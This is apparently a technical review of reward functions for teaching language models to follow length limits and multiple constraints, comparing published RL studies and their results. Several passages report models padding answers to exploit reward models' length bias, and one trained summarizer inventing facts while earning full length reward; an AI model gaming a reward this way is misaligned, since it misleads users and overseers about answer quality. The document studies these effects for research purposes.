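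Late in training, the graded reward can put too much weight on tiny length errors. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing, and small differences can produce large advantages. If the target is 100 words and the rollouts have 99, 100, 100 and 101, the graded advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. These push the policy strongly to correct one-word errors, which few readers would notice. With a 10% tolerance, all four rollouts pass and get the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

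A pass/fail reward also suits some uses better than a graded one. If a form rejects anything over 100 words, an answer of 101 words is as useless as one of 200, but a graded reward would score it higher. It may be best to start training with a graded reward, then switch to a pass/fail check with the tolerance the user would accept. When a prompt has several constraints, developers can also give partial credit for the share a response meets, however they score each one.

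### Flat rewards below a maximum

When the instruction sets a maximum length, the formula of Jie and colleagues gives the top score to any output under the limit. Fujikoshi and Okadome criticize this in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions* (KICSS 2025) because, with a limit of 100 words, a 30-word summary earns as much as a 90-word one, although the longer summary can usually cover more of the article.

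They compared four rewards with the same training setup. Let $D$ be the number of words by which an answer breaks its limit. The pass/fail reward is 1 if $D=0$ and 0 otherwise, and the plateau reward is $-D$, as in the work of Jie and colleagues. The other two rewards also penalize answers that keep a maximum or minimum but stop far from it. For a maximum of $T$ words and an answer of $L$ words, the extra distance is

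$$P = \max(0,\; T - L - 0.1\,T),$$

so an answer within 10% of the limit loses nothing. The linear proximity reward is $-D$ outside the limit and $-0.5P$ inside it. The exponential version is $e^{-0.01D}$ outside and $e^{-0.005P}$ inside.

The exponential curve flattens for large misses, so it is less sensitive to outliers. In the four-rollout example, it gives advantages of 1.02, 0.63, −0.05 and −1.60. The 200-word answer no longer lowers the mean enough to give the 130-word answer a positive advantage.

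Fujikoshi and Okadome trained two instruction-tuned models of about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1b-it, to summarize news in English and Japanese. They used groups of four rollouts and chose length targets at random, from 50 to 150 words for English. The table shows the percentage of the Llama model's English summaries that kept their limit, with 200 test prompts for each type of limit. A summary meets an "about" limit if its length is within 10% of the target.

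| Instruction | Untrained | Pass/fail | Plateau | Linear proximity | Exponential proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| About | 9.5 | 23.5 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| Within | 99.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| More than | 28.5 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 96.0 |
| Between | 33.0 | 56.5 | 83.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| All | 34.1 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 59.6 | 61.2 |

Of the trained models, those given the pass/fail reward did worst overall, and the reason is clearest on prompts that ask for an exact length. When 0.5% of answers pass, only about 2% of groups of four contain a success. Pass/fail training still cut the mean error on these prompts from 37 words to 25, perhaps because training on the other instructions carried over, but the graded rewards cut it to between 5.6 and 6.7 words. In Japanese, where the limits were in characters, pass/fail training did not raise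 overall compliance for either model. The plateau reward raised it from 29.8% to 54.1% for Llama and from 28.9% to 40.1% for Gemma.

Compliance with "within", the one limit that the untrained model already kept, fell from 99.0% to 61.5% with one proximity reward and 56.5% with the other. Fujikoshi and Okadome attribute the lower overall compliance to the risk of aiming near the boundary, where a summary can easily end up at 101 words. The misses were indeed small, averaging about five words per violation with the exponential reward.

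But the formulas also score some violations above valid answers. Under "within 100 words", a 50-word answer has $P=40$ and a linear reward of −20, the same as a 120-word answer. A 110-word answer scores higher than the 50-word one, even though it breaks the limit. A designer who wants fuller answers could avoid this by scoring every valid length above every invalid one and varying the reward with length only within each group.

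The flat reward also did not push the policy towards very short summaries here, which was the problem the proximity rewards were meant to solve. Judging by the reported scores, the plateau-trained model's summaries under "within" limits stopped on average about 19 words short of the 10% margin, compared with about 33 words for the untrained model. The mixture of instructions may explain this, since the same policy was also learning to write more than 100 words or exactly 100. A policy trained on maximums alone would not have those instructions to discourage very short summaries.

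The exponential reward did better with Gemma. In English, the model kept to the limit 57.4% of the time with the exponential reward and 57.1% with the plateau reward, and its average miss was smaller (5.1 words against 6.2). In Japanese, the rates were 43.4% and 40.1%. Fujikoshi and Okadome conclude that rewarding closeness to the limit may work better than a binary reward, and that the exponential version offers a good balance.

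The evidence for grading misses is much stronger than the evidence for any particular reward curve. Each figure comes from a single training run, and one comparison suggests that results can vary widely for reasons other than the curve. The published formulas for the plateau and linear proximity rewards are identical for "between" instructions, yet compliance was 83% with one and 65% with the other. Chance, spillover from the other instructions, or a difference between the code and the published formulas could explain the gap. A code difference is a real possibility because the two measures give different scores to the same "between" outputs when they should agree.

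None of the four rewards used the article. Two judge models, which were not given the limits, rated the English summaries for faithfulness, coverage, coherence and fluency, with a maximum total of 20. For Llama, one judge's average fell from 17.8 to between 17.0 and 17.2 with the three graded rewards. The drop was small, but some summaries contained serious errors. Asked to summarize a report on a fatal rafting accident within 60 words, a trained model wrote a 56-word summary that earned the full reward for length but gave the victim an invented age. It also said that her family was appealing against the verdict, when in fact the convicted men had ten days to appeal.

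### Budgets for reasoning

Mathematics problems with known answers make it possible to put correctness into the same reward. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this for reasoning models. Longer reasoning usually means better answers and higher costs, so the user may want to choose the budget. Aggarwal and Welleck added "Think for N tokens" to each problem, drew N at random from 100 to 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 700 steps. For an output of $n$ tokens and a target of $T$, the reward was

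$$r_{\text{exact}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\lvert T-n\rvert, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much length error counts against correctness. An error of about 3,333 tokens offsets the reward for a correct answer, so a correct solution that misses its target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, while a wrong one that hits its target exactly scores 0. In GRPO, the value of $\alpha$ matters only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the rollouts are correct, the correctness term cancels and the advantages depend entirely on length. Aggarwal and Welleck fixed $\alpha$ without much tuning, though other methods adjust the weight of the penalty during training.

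They call the resulting model L1-Exact. It has to use its whole budget even on an easy problem, so they trained it for another 120 steps to treat the number as a maximum. The result, L1-Max, used the reward

$$r_{\text{max}} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(T-n)+\delta,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \delta = 0.5,$$

where the clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. Prompts that asked for an exact length kept the first reward. Aggarwal and Welleck state the value of $\alpha$ only for L1-Exact. If it was the same here, a correct answer with a 2,000-token budget earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.35 at 2,500, and the reward reaches zero at about 3,667.

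This slope is the opposite of the one in Fujikoshi and Okadome's proximity rewards. They wanted a summary to fill the available space, whereas using fewer reasoning tokens saves money. The gradual decline above the limit is also deliberate. Aggarwal and Welleck argue that GRPO needs it to learn from violations, and that a correct answer slightly over budget should still score higher than a wrong one.

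Under the exact reward, a wrong answer still earns more for having the right length. The maximum reward is multiplied by correctness, so every wrong answer scores zero, and a group with no correct answer provides no training signal for keeping to the limit. But this also means the policy can't gain anything by giving a short, wrong answer.

The main figure reported for length control is a mean error of about 3% on mathematics. This compares the average output length with the target, so errors from outputs that are too long and too short cancel out. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18.4% for L1-Exact. The mean error rose to 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge, two areas outside the training data. The larger errors on knowledge questions came mainly at large token budgets, where the model had little to work out. Another 500 training steps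 reduced the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10.0% and roughly halved the mean errors in the other two areas, but slightly reduced accuracy at large budgets.

The limits lowered accuracy on mathematics only slightly. L1-Exact scored about one percentage point below Aggarwal and Welleck's comparison model, which was trained from the same base with a 4,000-token context and no length instructions. L1-Max matched the comparison model. Both L1 models did far better than budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning off at the budget or adds the word "Wait" to prolong it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, their advantage was 20 to 25 points. At similar output lengths, L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024 that does not produce long reasoning.

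*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes how NAVER Cloud later used both rewards to train a Korean and English reasoning model, in a separate stage for controlling the length of its reasoning. The team trained with the exact reward for about 300 steps to teach the model to match its token budget, then with the maximum reward for about 100 steps to shorten the reasoning where possible. To speed up learning, they used five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens instead of drawing budgets from a continuous range.

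NAVER Cloud had already encountered uninformative groups in the preceding stage, which trained the model on problems with verifiable answers. In that stage, the team removed prompts whose rollouts were all correct or all incorrect. They also used a penalty that grew gradually as a response passed the maximum length, because a harsh penalty for cut-off responses could punish sound reasoning just for being long.

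The instruction in the length-control stage was "Think for maximum N tokens", and the description gives no other wording for the first 300 steps. If the wording stayed the same, the exact reward penalized the model for finishing early even though the prompt allowed it, and the final 100 steps had to undo the effect of that penalty.

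## Rewarding several constraints at once

A user might write "explain photosynthesis in at most 100 words, mention chloroplasts, and keep the tone friendly". A simple program can count the words and search for the keyword, but it can't check whether the tone is friendly. GRPO uses a single reward for each rollout, so the developer has to decide how to check each constraint and how to combine the results.

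### Constraints that code can check

IF-RLVR, the method Pyatkin and colleagues propose, trains only on constraints a Python function can check, which excludes constraints like tone. They took requests from a public fine-tuning dataset and appended one or more constraints to each, up to six in some runs. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and the 29 they wrote for training. They used a list of known conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

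The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt with $n$ constraints is a weighted sum,

$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(y),$$

where $v_i$ is the result of check $i$ and $w_i$ combines the two weighting factors in their formula. If each check returns 1 or 0 and the weights are equal, the reward is proportional to the number of constraints met. Summing the checks gives GRPO the same advantages as averaging them, because all rollouts in a group share the same constraints.

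The table shows scores before and after training. The base models have no "before" scores because they lacked the chat format that the tests require.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
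| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

The IFEval gains are less interesting because the training prompts used IFEval's templates. None of IFBench's 58 constraints appeared in training, yet the Tülu model's score rose by 19 points. The model generalized to new constraints, but they were of fairly familiar kinds, since Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to teach copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests. The training also somewhat lowered the general quality of the answers.

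The base models did better on IFBench than the instruction-tuned ones, which Pyatkin and colleagues attribute to the reasoning that their prompt format encouraged. But the base models also had a limit of 10,240 tokens per response, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

### What carries over to unseen constraints

The Tülu model improved as much on length limits as on any other constraint, with its pass rate on IFEval's length checks rising from 69% to 89%. But training on other constraints doesn't seem to teach a model length limits. When Pyatkin and colleagues removed one category of constraint from training at a time, the IFEval score fell most without length or keywords and changed little without letter case or format.

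The range of numbers in the training prompts also affects how well the model follows limits. In one experiment, models trained on limits outside the test range (for example, maximums of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20) consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better. A developer who expects users to ask for anything from 20 to 500 words should therefore train on at least that range.

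Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also gave better results on IFEval and IFBench than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they paired a response that met every constraint with a response that broke at least one. Starting from Tülu 3's supervised model, GRPO scored 85.8 on IFEval and DPO scored 76.9. Starting from the later DPO model, GRPO scored 89.7 and DPO scored 79.7. The differences were much smaller on IFBench, where GRPO scored 28.6 and DPO 25.2 from the supervised model, and 30.6 and 29.3 from the DPO model.

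Those IFBench scores are also far below the 44.6 of the main Tülu run, although the better GRPO model came within three points of that run on IFEval. So a model can become very good at the constraints it trains on yet improve only a little on new ones.

### Constraints that need a judge

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into hard ones, which simple rules can check, and soft ones, which can be checked only by understanding the text. It treats length, format and keywords as hard, and everything else, such as style and content, as soft. Code checks the hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, judges the soft ones.

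A preliminary test supports this division. Each verifier saw an instruction and two responses and had to pick the response that followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code was right 60.6% of the time and the judge, QwQ-32B, was right 31.5% of the time. The judge did worst on length and keywords. When the worse response broke only soft constraints, the judge was right 48.1% of the time, which is better than code's 13.2% but still unreliable.

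The reward in VerIF is

$$R(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(y) + S(y)\big),$$

where $H$ is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the same for the soft constraints. It is therefore all-or-nothing within each group and gives partial credit between them. For the photosynthesis prompt, that produces some odd equivalences:

| Constraints the answer meets | Share met | VerIF | All or nothing |
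|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit only | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly tone only | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Word limit and keyword | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A friendly answer that is too long and omits chloroplasts earns as much as a dry one that meets both hard constraints.

Peng and colleagues built their training data from existing pairs of instructions and responses. A language model wrote constraints that each response already met, so few of the resulting prompts were unrealistic. A script set the length limits from the responses' actual lengths, because language models handle length limits badly. The resulting dataset had about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints were soft. Another model wrote the code to check the hard constraints, and the researchers found almost no errors when they reviewed it by hand.

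Tülu 3's supervised model was trained with GRPO, and the training was repeated with parts of the verifier removed. In the table, the Multi-IF score is for the third turn of a conversation, and CFBench covers a broad mixture of constraints.

| Checks used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
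| Judge for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The training run without code, which scored 76.2 on IFEval, left the hard constraints unchecked. When the judge checked them instead, the score was 81.7, only about three points lower than with code. Even with the hard constraints unchecked, training raised the score by eight points, although IFEval consists entirely of constraints a program can check.

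Training on the hard constraints alone gave the lowest scores, and on CFBench the model ended up worse than it started. Peng and colleagues conclude that checking constraints with code alone is suboptimal for training models to follow instructions. But Pyatkin and colleagues used code alone to train Tülu 3's supervised model and reached 85.8 on IFEval. The two papers' baseline scores differ, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. The results probably differ because every constraint in Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts had a checker, whereas Peng and colleagues' run left more than three quarters of the constraints unchecked.

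The quality of the judge matters a lot. The IFEval score fell to 76.9 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, a larger model that doesn't reason at length before answering. But reasoning is slow. QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs and about 180 seconds to judge each batch of 512 rollouts, roughly 80% of the time for a training step. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. It took about 120 seconds per batch on one GPU, and training with it gave an IFEval score of 80.0. Other researchers replace the large judge with a small classifier that learns without human labels.

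### Checklists for long answers

Long writing tasks involve many requirements that users don't spell out. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a large language model to turn each of 32,000 writing requests into a checklist and a target length. The checklists average 5.5 items and include unstated expectations as well as explicit demands. For a request to design a disk storage system, for instance, one item is whether the layout allows for future expansion.

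A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, judges whether the response meets each item fully, partly or not at all, for a score $s_i$ of 1, 0.5 or 0. The checklist reward is the average over $N$ items,

$$R_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

The length reward depends on the relative deviation $\delta = |L - T|/T$ of the response length $L$ from the target $T$:

$$R_L = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta \le 0.2,\\ e^{-0.5(\delta - 0.2)} & \text{if } \delta > 0.2. \end{cases}$$

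The total reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}(R_L + R_C)$. Length is nominally half of it but has much less influence, because the length reward curve is so flat. With a target of 2,000 words, any length from 1,600 to 2,400 earns the full length reward, and 4,000 words still earn 0.67. Even an empty response gets 0.67, because a response can't fall short of the target by more than 100%. Being too short can therefore lower the total reward by at most about 0.16, while each item on a five-item checklist is worth 0.1. This reward suits a long report, where a reader will accept 10% more or less, but would work poorly for a strict 100-word limit.

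On WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing tasks scored by a judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 57.0 to 78.6 out of 100. A comparison run, which also used Qwen3-8B as the judge but asked it to rate general quality, reached 70.3. Scores for meeting length requirements rose from 55.6 to 77.9, compared with 69.8 in the other run. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the length reward.

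A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.3 when trained with checklist verdicts from Qwen3-4B, but only 61.3 when trained with general ratings from the larger Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues point out that general ratings varied less than checklist verdicts within each group of rollouts. Since GRPO magnifies small differences, a policy trained on nearly equal ratings may learn mostly from noise.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback, which evaluates responses to general instructions against a checklist. A judge model scores each item, with help from programs where an item allows it, and the combined scores determine which of two responses DPO should prefer. The method improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks in the paper, including a six-point gain on InFoBench,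 which tests how well models follow detailed instructions.

A response can pass every item on a checklist and still read badly. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore add a rating of the whole response. Their reward combines a weighted checklist score $s_r$, the share $s_c$ of code checks passed, and the overall rating $s_g$, all between 0 and 1:

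$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}.$$

If a prompt has nothing for code to check, the reward formula leaves out $s_c$ and divides by $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the overall rating. This weight is gradually reduced during training.

This reward raised constraint-following and writing scores in all four models trained with it. For example, Qwen3-4B went from 83.4 to 86.5 on IFEval, from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench, and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative writing benchmark.

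How much a word limit affects this reward depends on what else the prompt asks for. With $\alpha = 1$, the limit controls a third of the reward if it is the only hard constraint, but only a fifteenth if the prompt has four other hard constraints.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

When a prompt has two constraints, averaging the two checks gives partial credit of 0.5 to an answer that meets only one, while an all-or-nothing reward gives it 0. The user asked for both, so the all-or-nothing reward is closer to what they want. The main argument for partial credit is that it gives the policy more to learn from. If a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one half the time, independently of the others, only about 3% of rollouts meet all five. About 60% of groups of 16 rollouts then contain no complete success and provide no signal under an all-or-nothing reward. With partial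 credit, almost every group contains some answers that score higher than others.

Responses rarely meet every constraint when the list is long. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses for their DPO experiment from five models, some of them very large, and the share that met every constraint ranged from 6% to 26%. Of the responses that did, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% to prompts with five.

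But partial credit can also hold training back. Shang and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments, that a policy may settle on answers that meet only the easier constraint. The table uses an invented starting policy and treats each row as a single answer. It applies the growth rule from their simplified model, which is probability times advantage.

| Constraints met | Starting probability | Partial reward | Logit growth | All-or-nothing reward | Logit growth |
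|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2% | 1 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Easier one only | 60% | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0 | −0.012 |
| Neither | 38% | 0 | −0.122 | 0 | −0.008 |

With partial credit, the average reward at the start is 0.32. The answer that meets one constraint beats this average by 0.18, but it is 30 times as likely as the complete answer, so its logit grows eight times as fast. The probability of the complete answer falls at first. As the one-constraint answer comes to dominate, the average reward approaches 0.5 and that answer's advantage approaches zero. The complete answer then has a large advantage, but its probability is so low that it rises very slowly. Under the all-or-nothing reward, only the complete answer scores above average.

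Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If $p$ is the starting probability of the best answer, escaping the mediocre one takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ units of time. Without a reward for the mediocre answer, training takes at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio between the two times, $p^{-1/13}$, grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero, but slowly.

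The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and a finite list of answers whose probabilities come from fixed features instead of a deep network. It also assumes different answers have unrelated features, so making one answer more likely doesn't directly help another. Shang and colleagues show that the mediocre answer need not block progress if its features are similar to the best answer's. Answers could easily have similar features when the task is to meet constraints, since learning to keep a word limit in one answer presumably helps in another.

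With exact gradients, even a very rare answer contributes to every update, whereas in real training an answer contributes only if the policy generates it. The theory therefore understates the risk of using the all-or-nothing reward.

To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues took 4,000 general prompts and added the same two IFBench constraints to each. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 rollouts per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, while the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. They then repeated the experiment with other pairs of constraints.

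When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

However, in the setting where the all-or-nothing reward beat partial credit, the model learned both constraints in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. A developer who can repeat failed runs may accept those odds. The large groups probably helped the all-or-nothing reward succeed. If 2% of rollouts meet both constraints, 86% of groups of 96 contain at least one success, but only 28% of groups of 16 do.

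Training with partial credit does not always stall when one constraint is easier. With some other pairs, Qwen3-1.7B started out far better at one constraint but still learned both quickly with partial credit. For some of these pairs the all-or-nothing reward failed, often because the model almost never met both constraints at the start. Shang and colleagues chose the pairs they report as examples of typical behaviour, so the results show that stalling can happen but not how often. IF-RLVR also used partial credit, with up to six constraints per prompt, and produced large gains, but Pyatkin and colleagues did not compare partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward.

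To choose between partial credit and an all-or-nothing reward, a developer can sample from the initial policy before training and measure how often it meets each constraint and how often it meets all of them. If most groups of samples contain a complete success, an all-or-nothing reward is the better choice, especially when one constraint is much easier than the rest. If complete successes are almost absent, training has to start with partial credit. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching from partial to all-or-nothing rewards during training worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

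Reducing the credit for the easier constraint works as a compromise only if the reduction is large. In the example with two constraints, lowering that credit from 0.5 to 0.2 still leaves the logit of the one-constraint answer growing twice as fast as that of the complete answer. The credit would have to drop below 0.05 before the one-constraint answer scored below average.

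## Why training on human preferences lengthens answers

A word counter can't measure how good an explanation is, so developers often add a score from a reward model. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so this score can conflict with the reward for staying under a maximum length.

Suppose a user asks for at most 100 words, and the reward model's score rises by 0.01 for each word between 100 and 200. A 180-word answer then scores 0.8 more than a 100-word one. With a bonus of 0.5 for keeping the limit, the 180-word answer still has the higher total, so training favours breaking the limit. With a bonus of 1, the 100-word answer has the higher total. Even then, the reward model pushes answers close to the limit, where a few extra words would break it. The same bias helps when the user sets a minimum length.

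### Length in the reward model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD).

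| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
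| Win rate of the longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation by sampling eight responses to each prompt and comparing their lengths with their rewards. The WebGPT figure is surprisingly high, given how weakly the labelers favoured longer answers. The reward model scored the two responses in most training pairs almost equally. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually got the higher one, even when that ranking was wrong.

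"A Long Way to Go" estimates how much of PPO's reward gain came from length by sorting outputs into bins 20 tokens wide. It compares the average reward before and after training within each bin, then averages these differences across bins. On WebGPT, the gain at equal length was only 2% of the total reward gain. That estimate is uncertain because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained outputs from both the original and trained models. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

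Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the length $\ell$ of the output:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{T} - 1\right|.$$

The target $T$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Judge models preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's about as often as they preferred ordinary PPO's. The judges' own bias towards length, if they have one, can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description.

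Early remedies were unreliable. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where answers shortened to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance.

These were small models by today's standards, but preferred responses still tend to be longer in more recent data. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how an Amazon team trained a 106-billion-parameter model, compares three public datasets. Preferred responses averaged 1,055 tokens against 624 for rejected ones in Arena Human Preference, 439 against 373 in HelpSteer3, and 79 against 73 in the older HH-RLHF.

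### Useful detail and padding

The extra text may still have been useful, because a longer answer can explain more. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to reward. Their bins show how much of the reward came with added length, but not whether readers gained anything from it.

Choosing the longest of several samples gives a rough estimate, without any training, of how much length improves answers. It helped on Stack, where technical questions may call for more detail, but did little for RLCD and nothing for WebGPT. A checklist like those used for long writing tasks would be a more direct test. A sentence adds detail if it lets the answer meet another item, and is probably padding if deleting it changes nothing on the list. Developers can also train a model to give shorter answers and measure how much quality is lost, though a judge that favors length may undervalue those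 answers. Comparing answers of equal length avoids that problem.

When a prompt states a length limit, it matters less what the extra words add. If a user asks for at most 100 words, a 180-word answer breaks the limit, even if the extra 80 words are informative.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Group relative reward rescaling (GR3) is a recent way to stop answers from growing during training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. For a rollout with quality reward $R_i$ and length $\ell_i$, in a group with mean length $\bar\ell$, the new reward is

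$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}.$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, a rollout of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

Li and colleagues multiply the quality score by a length factor because subtracting a length penalty lets the policy make up for poor quality with brevity. In the photosynthesis example, the invented quality scores are 0.9 for the good 180-word answer, 0.1 for the empty 17-word one and 0.8 for the good 30-word one. If the developer subtracts $0.4\,\ell_i/\bar\ell$, the long answer drops to −0.05 and the empty one to 0.01, so the empty answer ranks above the long one. Under GR3 the three rewards are 0.50, 0.09 and 0.71, so the short good answer ranks first and the empty one scores far below both good answers.

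Multiplication works only if rewards can't be negative, since shrinking a negative reward toward zero raises it. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the reward model's score for a reference response and pass the difference through the logistic function, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

They choose $\alpha$ by looking at a hypothetical rollout with the highest quality in its group and average length. Its advantage should not be negative, which means

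$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \ge \operatorname{mean}(\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_G).$$

Early in training, they try several values and keep the largest one for which this almost always holds (for example, in at least 99.9% of groups).

They tested GR3 on two Qwen3 models in non-reasoning mode. Each cell gives the benchmark score, followed by the mean length in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Before RL | GRPO | GR3 |
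|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard-Auto came from reinforcement learning itself, since ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 with the larger model. GR3 added 2.2 points and halved the length. The clearest sign of padding is in the last row, where GRPO nearly tripled the length of the smaller model's answers and the model's score fell below where it started.

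### Reasoning that the judge never sees

In reasoning models, most of the extra length may be in reasoning that the reward model doesn't score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that reasoning grew rapidly during RLHF. A judge model scored only the final answer, so padding the reasoning could not directly influence the score. NVIDIA therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking and compares it to a model using more computation to do better.

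That seems right, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning was useful. NVIDIA calls some of it redundant because the prompts in RLHF datasets seldom need much reasoning. A longer final answer can also still score higher if the judge prefers length.

NVIDIA's remedy, group relative length control (GRLC), handles the reasoning and the answer separately. For each part, it gives the shortest text in the group a weight of 1 and the longest a weight of 0:

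$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

The reward is then

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,(w_i^{\text{think}} - \bar w^{\text{think}}) + 0.5\,(w_i^{\text{answer}} - \bar w^{\text{answer}}),$$

where $\bar w$ is the group's mean weight. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its base reward reaches the 80th percentile of the group, and the same rule applies to the shortest answer. The judge's scores run from 1 to 5, so length can move one response past another by up to two points.

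Using relative lengths avoids penalizing answers to a hard question just because every good one is long. But dividing by the range exaggerates small differences. A group of answers between 98 and 102 words gets the same spread of weights as a group between 50 and 500. NVIDIA states that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, but gives no breakdown by benchmark.

### Keeping the sign of the quality advantage

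GR3 and GRLC both adjust the rewards before computing advantages, which can make training suppress a good response. For example, three answers might have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70 and lengths of 300, 100 and 50 words. On quality alone, the first two have positive advantages and the third has a negative one. GR3 changes the rewards to 0.48, 0.64 and 0.63, so the best answer now has a negative advantage and the worst has a positive one.

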